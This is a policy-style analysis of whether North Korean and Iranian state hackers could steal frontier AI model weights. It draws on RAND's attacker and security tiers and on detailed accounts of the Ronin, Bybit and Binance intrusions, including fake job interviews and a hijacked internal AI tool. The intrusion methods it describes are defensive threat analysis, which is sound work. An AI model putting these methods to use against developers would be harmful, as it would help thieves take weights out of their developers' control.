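# Capabilities of North Korean, Iranian and other mid-tier state hackers against AI developers

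## Model weights, and how attackers are ranked

North Korea and Iran are mid-tier states in hacking. Each runs a standing program, but analysts generally rank both below the United States, China and Russia. Vietnam and some others are in the same tier. Such states might want to copy the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most capable, or "frontier", AI models, which are built by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. RAND, a US policy research organization, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that no developer could yet protect weights from the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In the meantime, developers can have partial security, which stops weaker attackers but would probably fail against China or Russia. Its value depends heavily on whether North Korea and Iran count among the weaker attackers.

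### What a thief would copy

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Training is the expensive part, and RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids the training bill, the data collection and the research behind them. The thief still needs computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The thief also needs the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than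 the weights, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

An attacker needs only one copy of a model's weights, because a copied file works exactly as well as the original and the developer cannot recall it. Customers normally reach a frontier model through the developer's own servers, where the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer has none of these controls over a stolen copy. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that when developers deliberately publish a model's weights, users can run it on their own or rented machines, which limits anyone's ability to monitor what they do. The same is true of stolen weights. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly, referring to models from Meta and the French company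 Mistral.

It also does not matter which copy of the weights a thief gets. Copies sit on the machines used to train the model, run researchers' experiments and serve customers. There may also be backups and neglected checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). RAND lists less secure copies like these as a separate route to theft.

The size of a model's weight file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters take up about one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. A portable drive holds that easily, but sending it over a network takes longer. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so moving it would take about 22 hours at a steady 100 million bits per second, or about 93 days at one million. RAND therefore treats size as an advantage for the defender, who can look for large transfers or cap the rate at which data leaves.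 The experts it interviewed argued heatedly over such caps, some calling them incredibly useful and others ineffective and too much of a burden on legitimate work. Size alone does not protect a file. RAND mentions that in 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because a single access token carried wider permissions than intended.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the research ideas behind the models. These ideas are harder to contain than weights, which are a fixed object in a known place, because they can leave a company through a conversation or a glance at a screen. A state that cannot steal the weights might settle for the ideas.

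### The stages of an intrusion

Initial access is the attacker's first foothold, such as one employee's laptop or password. Attackers often get it by sending a deceptive message or by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords against many accounts. Some tamper with software or a supplier that the victim trusts (a supply-chain compromise). Others use a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker has not yet fixed.

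The first machine an attacker breaks into rarely holds the data they want. Lateral movement is moving from that machine to other machines and accounts in the same organization, usually by collecting more passwords and permissions. Exfiltration is copying the data out of the network, ideally without anyone noticing.

RAND describes two older cases that show the pattern. Iranian hackers broke into a poorly protected test server at the Sands casino company, found a senior systems engineer's credentials there, and used them to compromise the rest of the network. They wanted to wipe computers rather than steal data. The thieves who stole customer data from the US retailer Target first compromised a heating and ventilation contractor, then used its access to enter Target's network and reach the systems that stored the data.

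RAND catalogues 38 techniques that could advance a theft of weights, from phishing to armed break-in, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a real campaign chains several together. We therefore have to assess a group's skill at each stage separately. A record of fooling employees into opening files is good evidence that a group can gain initial access, but very little evidence that it can move a terabyte past people who are watching for it.

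### RAND's five tiers of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. Each covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" those of a specified team with a set time and budget. The 2026 report reprints the definitions unchanged. The table keeps RAND's wording in quotation marks.

| Tier and title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
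|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, "Amateur attempts" | "a single individual with some limited professional expertise in information security" | "several days" | "up to $1,000" | "no preexisting infrastructure or access to the organization" |
| OC2, "Professional opportunistic efforts" | "a single individual who is broadly capable in information security" | "several weeks" | "up to $10,000" | "preexisting personal cyber infrastructure", no access |
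| OC3, "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" | "ten individuals who are experienced professionals in information security" | "several months" | "up to $1 million" | "major preexisting cyberattack infrastructure", no access |
| OC4, "Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | "100 individuals who have experience in a variety of relevant professions" | "a year" | "up to $10 million" | "vast infrastructure and access to state resources" |
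| OC5, "Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" | "1,000 individuals", their expertise "years ahead of the (public) state of the art" | "years" | "up to $1 billion" | "state-level infrastructure and access developed over decades" |

The relevant professions in OC4 and OC5 include hacking, physical operations and spying through human sources, and the state resources include legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. OC3 is the only category that also covers insiders. A disgruntled senior researcher has far less skill and money than a criminal syndicate but already has access. RAND grouped the two because robust defence against either costs about the same.

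The five security levels correspond to the five attacker tiers. An SL1 system "can likely thwart amateur attempts". SL2 likely stops most opportunistic professionals, SL3 likely stops crime syndicates or insiders, and SL4 likely stops most standard operations by the leading institutions. The claim for SL5 is weaker, since such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top states.

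SL1 includes multifactor login, access logs and ordinary commercial security products. SL2 keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and has outsiders test the defences. SL3 lets staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and adds a program against insider threats. SL4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. SL5 moves all weights not used to serve customers onto a network with no outside connection. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

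These pairings are based on the judgment of about thirty experts, and nobody has measured them in trials. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL5 is still being developed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, sets out the parts that take years to build, so that developers can still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

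### Where North Korea and Iran fall

RAND's definitions of attacker tiers name no country, and its discussion of attackers doesn't place North Korea or Iran in a tier. North Korea does appear in a list of figures meant to show how much highly resourced states invest in hacking. Its figure, from a 2015 BBC interview with a defector, is 10 to 20 percent of the military budget, or around $400 million to $800 million.

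If that sum is annual and roughly right, it would pay for 40 to 80 operations at the OC4 ceiling of $10 million, but would not cover a single OC5 operation at the full $1 billion. This is a crude estimate from an old and doubtful number, and it leaves out the standing infrastructure that OC4 assumes, but it suggests that lack of money alone would not keep North Korea out of OC4. RAND gives no comparable figure for Iran. It also says that OC4 includes the work of "many foreign intelligence agencies across the world", which could include both countries' services but doesn't establish that either works at that level.

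RAND's tiers classify operations rather than countries, so one country can appear at several tiers. RAND defines each tier by what is "available to the operation", and says that the tier titles are only examples, which the definitions override. It estimates that a leading state runs more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. OC2 includes "capable hacker groups when executing untargeted or lower-priority attacks". Most of the North Korean and Iranian hacking that the public sees may be of this kind, spread over thousands of targets. If either government decided that one AI company's weights mattered more than anything else, it could assign a hundred people to stealing them for a year, and the operation would look quite different from its hackers' usual work.

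A government can reassign people and money within weeks, but it cannot quickly acquire techniques years ahead of public knowledge, or access that rivals have built up over decades. These are a large part of what separates OC5 from OC4. So a mid-tier state that concentrates its effort might plausibly climb from OC3 to OC4, but reaching OC5 looks much less likely. The open question about partial security is therefore mostly whether SL3 on RAND's scale would be enough against these states or a developer would need SL4.

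The definitions of OC1 to OC3 assume that outside attackers start with no access to the organization. A state that gets its own worker hired is therefore hard to place on a single scale, because it combines an insider's position with a government's backing. Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's chances. If a defence stops nine in ten attempts, and each is independent of the others, ten attempts have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since defenders learn from the ones they catch, but a patient mid-tier state can still have a better chance of succeeding over many operations than in any single one.

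### Attribution and the names of the groups

Attribution is the judgment that a particular state or group carried out an attack. Investigators usually start by grouping intrusions that seem to come from the same attacker, based on reused code, shared servers, similar methods or, in cryptocurrency thefts, shared wallets. They then link the group of intrusions to a government using the attacker's targets, language, working hours and mistakes, as well as intercepted communications or human sources when a state is investigating. Careful investigators state how confident they are, because most of these clues can mislead. For example, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false traces of North Korean involvement, planted by Russian military intelligence officers whom US prosecutors later charged.

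The public record also overrepresents attacks that somebody noticed. Copying a file is harder to notice than stealing money because the original stays in place. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a public case of a given state stealing weights is therefore weaker evidence that it hasn't done so than the same lack would be for bank robbery.

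*Google change le nom des hackers les plus traqués au monde* (Baba Aissa, 2026) points out that companies name the clusters because they seldom know who is behind them. Names differ because each company sees only its own customers' networks and defines groups by what it finds there, so two companies' groups may overlap without matching. *Google rolls out new naming system for cyber threat actors* (Tarre, 2026) reports that even Google had two systems, which developed separately in its Threat Analysis Group and in Mandiant, a security firm it had bought.

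Google merged the two systems in July 2026. Each new name has two words, and the second indicates the country or motive: NEPTUNE for North Korea, ION for Iran, CASTLE for China, RELIC for Russia and COMET for criminals, according to TechRadar's *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats*. Clusters under early investigation keep the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized". The table lists the groups most relevant here, with new names from Google Cloud's list where it has them.

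| Group | State | Other names | Known for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraderTraitor (the FBI's name) | North Korea | UNC4899 | Thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges, including Bybit in 2025 |
| UNC1069 | North Korea | MASAN, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | Stealing money and tampering with developers' software |
| Kimsuky | North Korea | APT43 | Gathering intelligence |
| Andariel | North Korea | APT45, GRASS NEPTUNE | Gathering intelligence |
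| APT42 | Iran | CALANQUE, CALANQUE ION | Impersonating people by email |
| APT33 | Iran | BLEAK ION | Password spraying |

Press reports also often use the name Lazarus, sometimes for a single North Korean group and sometimes for nearly all of the country's hackers. A newspaper may therefore attribute an attack to Lazarus that the FBI attributes to TraderTraitor and Google attributes to UNC4899.

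## North Korea's growth from wiping computers to stealing billions

North Korea's hackers began with disruption and later turned to theft. In 2009 and 2011 they flooded South Korean websites with traffic to knock them offline, an attack that doesn't require breaking into them. In October 2026 they took about $6.4 billion in a single evening from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The operations in between show which skills they gained and roughly when.

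### From DarkSeoul to Ronin

In the DarkSeoul attack of March 2013, the hackers wiped tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters. They had to get inside several large organizations, stay unnoticed and then strike them all at once. A 2025 report on North Korea (the DPRK), *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions*, attributes the attack to Andariel. The report is by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which represents eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan.

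The attack on Sony Pictures in November 2014 was retaliation for *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating Kim Jong Un. This time the hackers copied data in bulk before wiping anything, then published emails and unreleased films. They claimed to have taken 100 terabytes, which nobody has confirmed. The attack looks more like a theft of model weights than any other operation described here.

In February 2016 the hackers tried to steal about $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank. They broke into the bank's systems, learned how it made payments, and sent orders imitating its usual ones over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to instruct each other. Other banks stopped most of the transfers, but the hackers got away with $81 million.

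In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which encrypted files and demanded payment, spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. North Korea had not attacked on that scale before. Its hackers used an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency rather than finding the flaw themselves, and Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack. WannaCry earned very little, and a British researcher halted it by registering a web address that he found in its code.

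By then the government had a specialized team for stealing cryptocurrency, set up in 2016 or 2017 according to the Monitoring Team. Its early victims were easy to rob because exchanges kept customers' funds in internet-connected "hot wallets" and had little monitoring, according to the security firm CertiK's *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026). Coincheck, a Japanese exchange, lost $530 million this way in 2018.

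The Ronin theft of March 2022 took more work. Ronin is a payment network for an online game, and each transfer needed approval from five of nine computers called validators. A fake recruiter on LinkedIn put a senior engineer through several interviews and sent him a job offer in a file that contained spyware. The hackers used his computer to reach four validators, and they got the fifth through an old permission that nobody had revoked. They stole about $624 million, and nobody noticed for six days. They had gone from one employee's computer to the company's most closely held keys, and the route to an AI developer's model weights is roughly the same.

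### The record years

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted 47 North Korean thefts worth $1.34 billion in 2024, up from 20 worth $660.5 million in 2023, according to The Record's *Chainalysis: $2.2 billion stolen from crypto platforms in 2024 cyberattacks*. It counted at least $2.02 billion stolen by North Korea in 2025, in an analysis that Asia Times republished. That was 59 percent of all cryptocurrency stolen that year, according to Garcia (2025) in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*. Nearly three-quarters of North Korea's total came from a single theft, at the exchange Bybit.

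Two large thefts followed in April 2026. TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, found in *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) that together they made up 3 percent of the year's incidents through April but 76 percent of the money stolen.

Hackers stole $285 million from Drift, a trading platform, on April 1. Intermediaries with invented careers had spent about six months befriending Drift's contributors at conferences, and had deposited millions of dollars. CertiK says these intermediaries were not North Korean. The hackers got the people who jointly controlled the platform to sign routine-looking transactions in advance. In late March, a change to Drift's settings removed the waiting period on such transactions, and the hackers then took the money in about 12 minutes. TRM Labs thinks the face-to-face meetings may be a first for North Korea's cryptocurrency thieves.

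KelpDAO lost $292 million on April 18 through a "bridge" that releases tokens on one blockchain once the matching tokens on another have been destroyed. A single verifier checked that the tokens had been destroyed. The hackers took over two of the servers that supplied it with data and flooded the others with traffic, so that it relied on the two they controlled. It then approved a release although no tokens had been destroyed. TRM attributes the KelpDAO theft to TraderTraitor and the Drift theft to a different North Korean group, so North Korea probably has at least two teams capable of thefts on this scale.

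Hackers then stole $6.36 billion from Binance, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published the day after the theft. That is about half of everything the firm has attributed to North Korea since 2017. *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) equates the loss to 22 percent of the country's gross domestic product in 2025.

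Without the Binance theft, 2026 would not have been a record year. TRM puts North Korean thefts for the year to October 30 at $7.4 billion, or 85 percent of all cryptocurrency stolen. Excluding Binance leaves about $1 billion, less than in 2024 or 2025, and lowers the share to around 44 percent. The same caution applies to the average loss per North Korean attack, which Lee, citing Chainalysis, reports rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026. If Chainalysis's total for 2026 is close to TRM's, that average implies about 40 attacks, and the 39 other than Binance would have averaged under $30 million each.

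### How tracing firms arrive at their totals

Most blockchains are public ledgers, so anyone can see the amount and time of each transfer and the addresses involved, but not who controls those addresses. After a theft, a tracing firm follows the stolen money and also checks who funded the wallets used to prepare the attack. It then looks for links to thefts it has already attributed. For example, part of the money used to prepare the KelpDAO attack was traced to a 2018 wallet belonging to Wu Huihui, a Chinese broker whom US prosecutors charged in 2023 with laundering cryptocurrency stolen by North Korea. More came from an earlier theft that TRM attributes to TraderTraitor.

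Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) also attributes the theft to TraderTraitor based on blockchain activity in the hours that followed. According to 이 (2026), in *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정*, Chainalysis saw the proceeds mix with money stolen a month earlier from another exchange, Bitget.

Laundering habits are a further clue. Chainalysis found that North Korea's launderers move most of the money in transfers of under $500,000 and typically take about 45 days. This seems weaker evidence than a shared wallet, because Chinese intermediaries handle almost all of the later laundering, according to TRM, and other thieves could presumably hire them. A firm that wrongly attributes one theft may also repeat the error by attributing the next one based on its links to the first. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026)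 reports that the FBI also blamed TraderTraitor for the Binance theft. This is a partial check on the attribution, since the FBI can draw on more than the ledger.

Finally, the firm adds up the dollar value of each theft on the day it happened. A rise in the price of bitcoin therefore raises the totals even if the hackers don't improve.

The estimates differ mainly because the organisations behind them require different levels of certainty and count different incidents. The Monitoring Team's total for 2024 is lower than Chainalysis's because it includes only thefts that its governments could attribute "with a high degree of certainty". Chainalysis first put the 2023 total at $1 billion, then cut it by a third after deciding that other hackers were probably behind some of the larger thefts, according to Security Boulevard's *North Korean Hackers Stole $1.34 Billion in Crypto in 2024* (2024).

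Estimates of the number of North Korean thefts in 2025 differ far more than estimates of the money stolen. Chainalysis recorded a 74 percent drop in attacks, which would leave about a dozen if the comparison is with the 47 in 2024. CertiK counted 79, yet the two firms' dollar totals are within about 2 percent of each other. The totals are close because a few very large thefts make up most of the money, and every tracker includes them.

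North Korea's share of all thefts is the least stable figure because it also depends on how much others stole and when the count ends. TRM's half-year count, which the Thai news site RYT9 reported in July 2026, put the share ten percentage points below TRM's April figure, although North Korea had stolen more in the meantime.

| Period | Count | North Korean thefts | Share of all thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
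| 2024 | Chainalysis, in The Record | $1.34 billion | 61% (calculated from its totals) |
| 2024 | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | at least $1.19 billion | none given |
| 2024 | TRM Labs | none given | 39% |
| 2025 | Chainalysis, in Garcia | about $2 billion | 59% |
| 2025 | CertiK, in *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* | $2.06 billion | about 60% |
| January to April 2026 | TRM Labs | $577 million | 76% |
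| Early 2026 | CertiK, in *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* | $621 million | 55% |
| January to June 2026 | TRM, in RYT9 | $643 million | 66% |
| January to October 30, 2026 | TRM Labs | $7.4 billion | 85% |

Governments' totals broadly match the firms'. The Monitoring Team counted $1.65 billion for the first nine months of 2025, and the US State Department later added $400 million for the following three months, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). But this is not fully independent confirmation, because Chainalysis contributed to the Monitoring Team's work.

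### The organization behind the thefts

Most of North Korea's hacking expertise is in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence agency. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes at least seven hacking groups inside the bureau. Four of them, including TraderTraitor and CryptoCore (which Google calls UNC1069), belong to the 110 Research Institute, which probably has the most hackers and works largely on raising money. Kimsuky belongs to the 63 Research Center and Andariel to Office 970. One of the team's member governments believes Kim Jong Un can probably give orders directly to individual hacking units for important operations. If so, he could quickly switch the best units from attacking cryptocurrency exchanges to attacking an AI developer.

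CertiK cites a US Army estimate of about 7,000 people across North Korea's hacking units, and says they work at least 15 hours a day, six days a week. RAND's definition of an OC4 operation assumes 100 people, so a small part of that workforce could staff several such operations if they had the right skills, but the estimate doesn't cover how many do.

The state picks schoolchildren who are good at mathematics and science. Lee reports that it gives them three to five years of specialized training. The best go on to elite universities, including Moranbong University, which has long supplied the bureau with graduates, often from well-connected families.

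Some hackers work abroad under the names of front companies. So do North Korea's IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and send their pay home. The Monitoring Team estimated that 1,000 to 1,500 IT workers were in China and found plans to send several more delegations to Russia. It also found that IT workers hack too and increasingly share methods with the hacking units, so more people may be available for an operation than just the official hackers.

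The Monitoring Team describes the program's sophistication as "approaching the cyber programs of China and Russia". If that is right, partial security depends on a gap that is already narrow. But the team cites only unpublished information from a member government and does not say which skills it compared. The public record of thefts provides a partial test of the claim.

### How much skill the thefts demonstrate

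The amount stolen is a poor measure of skill because it depends heavily on how much of the victim's money was within reach. CertiK rated the sophistication of the Ronin theft as medium, Bybit as high and Drift as extreme, yet Drift brought in the least money of the three, and only about half as much as the simple theft from Coincheck. The methods are better evidence of growing skill. The hackers fooled one engineer at Ronin, attacked Bybit through a supplier's software, and ran something close to a traditional spying operation against Drift.

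The totals also leave out failed attempts. If a company stops a theft before any money moves, nothing appears on the blockchain, and the company has little reason to announce it. The 47 successful thefts of 2024 could have come from 60 attempts or from 6,000. A thief who wants money can try hundreds of companies and rob whichever is weakest, but only a handful of companies have frontier weights, so the totals don't show how often the hackers would succeed against a particular one. This objection applies less to Bybit and Binance, which were among the largest exchanges in the world and had good reason to expect an attack.

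It is hard to say whether cryptocurrency companies are easier targets than AI developers. These same groups have attacked them for nearly a decade, and they lose money at once when security fails, so the survivors ought to be fairly well defended. AI developers have less experience with such attacks, and many of their researchers need to work with the weights. But many cryptocurrency projects are small and young, and the sector may just be where money was easiest to steal. Gerut (2026) reports in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* that CrowdStrike, a security company, expects financial firms to be next. If North Korea's hackers do as well there, it will be harder to attribute their success to easy targets.

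The thefts are most informative about the early stages of an intrusion. North Korea's hackers are clearly very good at initial access. Chainalysis reported in December 2025 that they were posing as recruiters for AI companies and using fake technical interviews to collect passwords, source code and remote access to the victim's current employer. They could use the same approach on an AI developer's engineers with little change. They are also good at lateral movement. CertiK notes that they often stay inside a network for months, and that in at least five large exchange thefts investigators first suspected an insider because the thieves knew the company so well.

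Stealing model weights requires copying far more data than stealing cryptocurrency. The key that controls a cryptocurrency wallet is typically 32 bytes long, and thieves often do not need to copy it if they can get someone to approve a transfer. Being noticed also matters less to them, because most transfers are irreversible. They emptied Drift in 12 minutes and took most of the Binance money in about 20. Copying a terabyte of weights could take most of a day, and the developer can stop the theft at any point. None of the cryptocurrency thefts showed whether North Korea can copy that much data from a company that is watching for it. The closest precedent is the Sony attack, which is twelve years old.

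Whatever the thefts show about North Korea's skill, the stolen money could fund more expensive operations. On the 2015 estimate of its hacking budget, North Korea could not have paid for a single OC5 operation at the full $1 billion. After the Binance theft, companies and network operators froze nearly $2.7 billion, but TRM Labs found that the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer can freeze. If North Korea can launder even half of that, a lack of expertise and long-established access, rather than money, keeps it out of OC5.

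## Victims' reports on the Bybit and Binance thefts

Blockchains record when money left a wallet, but most of the evidence of how thieves reached the wallet is on the computers of the victim and its suppliers. Those companies and the investigators they hire therefore control how much the public learns. After the thefts from Bybit in February 2025 and Binance in October 2026, they published enough to trace each theft from one employee's computer to the transfers.

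### How the hackers robbed Bybit through a supplier

Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, kept much of its ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay on devices with no internet connection. Several staff had to approve each transfer, using separate hardware devices. They prepared and approved transfers on a web page run by Safe, a company that makes software for jointly controlled wallets, and the hackers broke into Safe rather than Bybit.

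Safe investigated with the security firm Mandiant and reported in March 2025 that the intrusion had begun on February 4. One of its developers had run a supposed stock-investment simulator on a Mac. The program connected to a server controlled by the hackers, who took over the machine. They later deleted their malware and command history, and the program was gone by the time investigators looked for it. Safe therefore could not establish how the hackers had persuaded the developer to run it.

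The developer was one of very few people with extensive access to Safe's account at Amazon Web Services, which hosted the web page. The hackers tried and failed to register their own device for multifactor login to that account, then copied the temporary tokens that keep a user logged in. Safe required a new login every 12 hours, so the tokens soon expired and the hackers had to fit their work around the developer's working day. They spent about two weeks exploring the account.

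On February 19 they replaced a script on the page with an altered copy. It worked normally for Safe's other customers and changed only transfers from Bybit's wallet, or from one other address that the hackers probably used for testing. Two days later Bybit's staff started a routine transfer from the cold wallet. The page showed them the transfer they expected but sent their hardware devices a different instruction, which gave the hackers control of the wallet. The devices displayed this instruction only as code that was hard to interpret. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, approved it last and later said that he had not fully checked what the device displayed. The hackers took about $1.5 billion. They put the original script back two minutes after the malicious transaction.

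Bybit's approval process relied on several people not all making the same mistake, but the approvers were all looking at the same page, so the same deception worked on all of them. Safe's login rules slowed the hackers but did not stop them, and neither company noticed anything in the 17 days before the money moved. By April 2025, according to Zhou, other companies had frozen only about 4 percent of the money.

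The hackers' restraint is perhaps the most worrying part of the Bybit theft for an AI developer. Their code reached all of Safe's customers, but they used it only against Bybit. Robbing smaller customers first would have brought in money sooner but would probably have exposed the hackers. A thief who wants model weights must also be willing to leave a foothold unused until it leads to the system that holds them.

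### Five months at Binance

Binance published its incident report on November 3, 2026, five days after the theft, and identified the three engineers involved only as A, B and C. Engineer A worked on the systems that run the exchange's wallets. In June, according to Binance (2026), he searched online for a popular AI coding tool and ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that he had clicked on a malicious search advertisement.

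Binance's security team noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed all the related credentials. By then the hackers had learned what Engineer A did and which colleagues worked with him on the wallets.

In September someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a genuine job-hunting site, where his profile mentioned Binance. A supposed human resources representative interviewed him by live video and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win his trust. A supposed chief executive then interviewed him in a chat app. Near the end of that interview, Engineer B was told to download a coding assignment onto his work computer. As he set up the assignment, malicious code ran and replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a version that received commands from the hackers' server. His computer's security software did not detect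 it.

On October 20 the hackers used Engineer B's computer to get into an internal AI tool, then used the tool to take over the computers of Engineers A and C. Engineer A had been hacked before and was using a new computer and new credentials. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had more power over employees' computers than it needed. The hackers found a token on Engineer A's computer, a stored credential that let its holder deploy containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers.

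They waited another nine days. On October 29 they logged on to Engineer C's computer between 17:15 and 19:56, used the credentials stolen from Engineer A to deploy a container, and ran a malicious script from it. The script gave them access to the internal service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

The signing service accepted the hackers' requests, so they did not need to steal any keys, and the transfers bypassed the normal withdrawal process. The Ethereum wallet they attacked had no single key to steal because Binance used multi-party computation, in which several machines hold separate parts of a key and sign together.

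The hackers made the first transfers between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, taking 233.46 million XRP from five "hot" wallets and large sums of two other cryptocurrencies, Solana and Optimism. Binance's staff then received an internal alert about large transfers and began to investigate. Binance lists the loss of 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.4 billion, after this alert. If the list is in chronological order, the hackers took the bitcoin after the company had been warned.

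Ethereum caused the longest delay. The owner of an Ethereum account can authorize a program on the blockchain to act for the account, and the hackers used the signing service to authorize their own program. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the authorization remained in effect because it existed on the blockchain rather than in Binance's systems. Cancelling it required another signature from the same wallet. There was no single key to sign with, so Binance's engineers first had to devise a special procedure. The last unauthorized transfer went through at 23:56, and Binance cancelled the authorization at 00:10, about four hours after the thefts began.

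### What stopped the hackers, and what they got past

Apart from the theft, Binance says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. It says the attackers' methods included fake interviews, tampered software packages, browser extensions and fake video-call apps. The count is one of the few public figures for failed attempts.

The 57 cases probably range from clumsy messages to serious intrusions, so they don't give a reliable success rate. But they do show how hard defense is, because a company that faces 58 independent attempts in a year needs about a 98.8 percent chance of stopping each one to have an even chance of stopping them all.

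Most of the failures at Binance happened inside the company, after the first infection. A stored token let someone at an engineer's computer put new software on the wallet servers, and the signing service then carried out that software's instructions. The alert came only once money was moving. Splitting the key worked as intended, since Binance found no evidence that any key had leaked, but it did not prevent misuse of the signing service, and it then slowed the company's response.

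Other companies limited the loss more than Binance did. Tether and Circle, which issue cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, were among those that quickly froze funds, according to Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026). Binance said $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion stolen, or about 45 percent, had been frozen or intercepted. TRM Labs gave a slightly lower figure, and both figures depend on market prices.

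The rest of the stolen funds moved too fast for most defenders. The tracing firm Elliptic found that the launderers had used about 12,000 wallets and moved funds to a new one every 25 seconds (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Elliptic's co-founder thought this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision rather than an AI agent. Several platforms also argued that they are decentralized and cannot block anyone.

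Freezing may hurt North Korea less than the 45 percent figure suggests. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and the launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. The companies that acted within minutes may have caught funds before any such handover.

### Fake job interviews as a way in

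North Korea's hackers had used simpler forms of the approach to Engineer B since at least the Ronin theft of 2022. In 2024 a supposed recruiter on LinkedIn sent a malicious script, presented as a pre-employment test, to an employee of Ginco, a Japanese wallet software company. The FBI and Japanese police concluded that TraderTraitor used the employee's access to alter a transfer by one of Ginco's customers, the exchange DMM Bitcoin, and stole $308 million. The hackers had combined a fake job test with an attack through a supplier the year before they robbed Bybit.

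Interviews suit this kind of attack because programmers expect to run unfamiliar code in them. An employee who would never open a stranger's program at work may do so while an interviewer waits on a call. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), Engineer B was also looking for a new job. Someone in that position is unlikely to ask his employer's security team to check the assignment, or to report it if something seems wrong afterwards.

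Attackers could use the same trick on AI developers' staff. Many researchers and engineers name their employer on public profiles, and rival companies compete to recruit them, so an unexpected job offer is not suspicious in itself.

However, the attack works only if the candidate runs the code on a work computer. A company can restrict which programs run there and give staff an isolated machine for unfamiliar code. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, whom Muncaster quotes, argued for tighter controls on what employees can download and run, but conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting their work. This is at least as true of AI researchers' laptops, because they constantly install and test new code. An AI company should therefore probably assume that some laptops will be compromised and ensure that access to a laptop alone is not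 enough to reach the model weights.

### The FBI's attribution and North Korea's denial

On October 31, two days after the Binance theft, the FBI said North Korea was responsible and described the theft as part of TraderTraitor (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The bureau had worked with the Secret Service and the US tax authority's criminal investigators. It published addresses that held the stolen funds and asked companies to block them. The FBI had also attributed the Bybit theft to TraderTraitor, five days after it happened.

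On November 2, Kim Yo Jong, a senior party official and the sister of Kim Jong Un, issued a statement denying North Korean involvement in the Binance theft. She accused the United States of "blindly linking" her country to cybercrime whenever it occurs internationally, according to Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026). ABC News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe* (2026) quotes her as calling the U.S. accusation "a trite provocation".

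North Korea's denial is weak evidence, because a government would be expected to deny a theft of this size whether or not it was guilty. North Korea also denied attacking Sony and releasing WannaCry. The FBI named North Korea while investigators were still discovering new points of entry, which could be a reason for doubt, but the attribution doesn't depend on knowing them all. Chainalysis reached the same conclusion by tracing the stolen money.

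According to Claims Journal, Binance attributed the theft to North Korea, but the company's report cites the FBI for this, so the report should not count as further confirmation.

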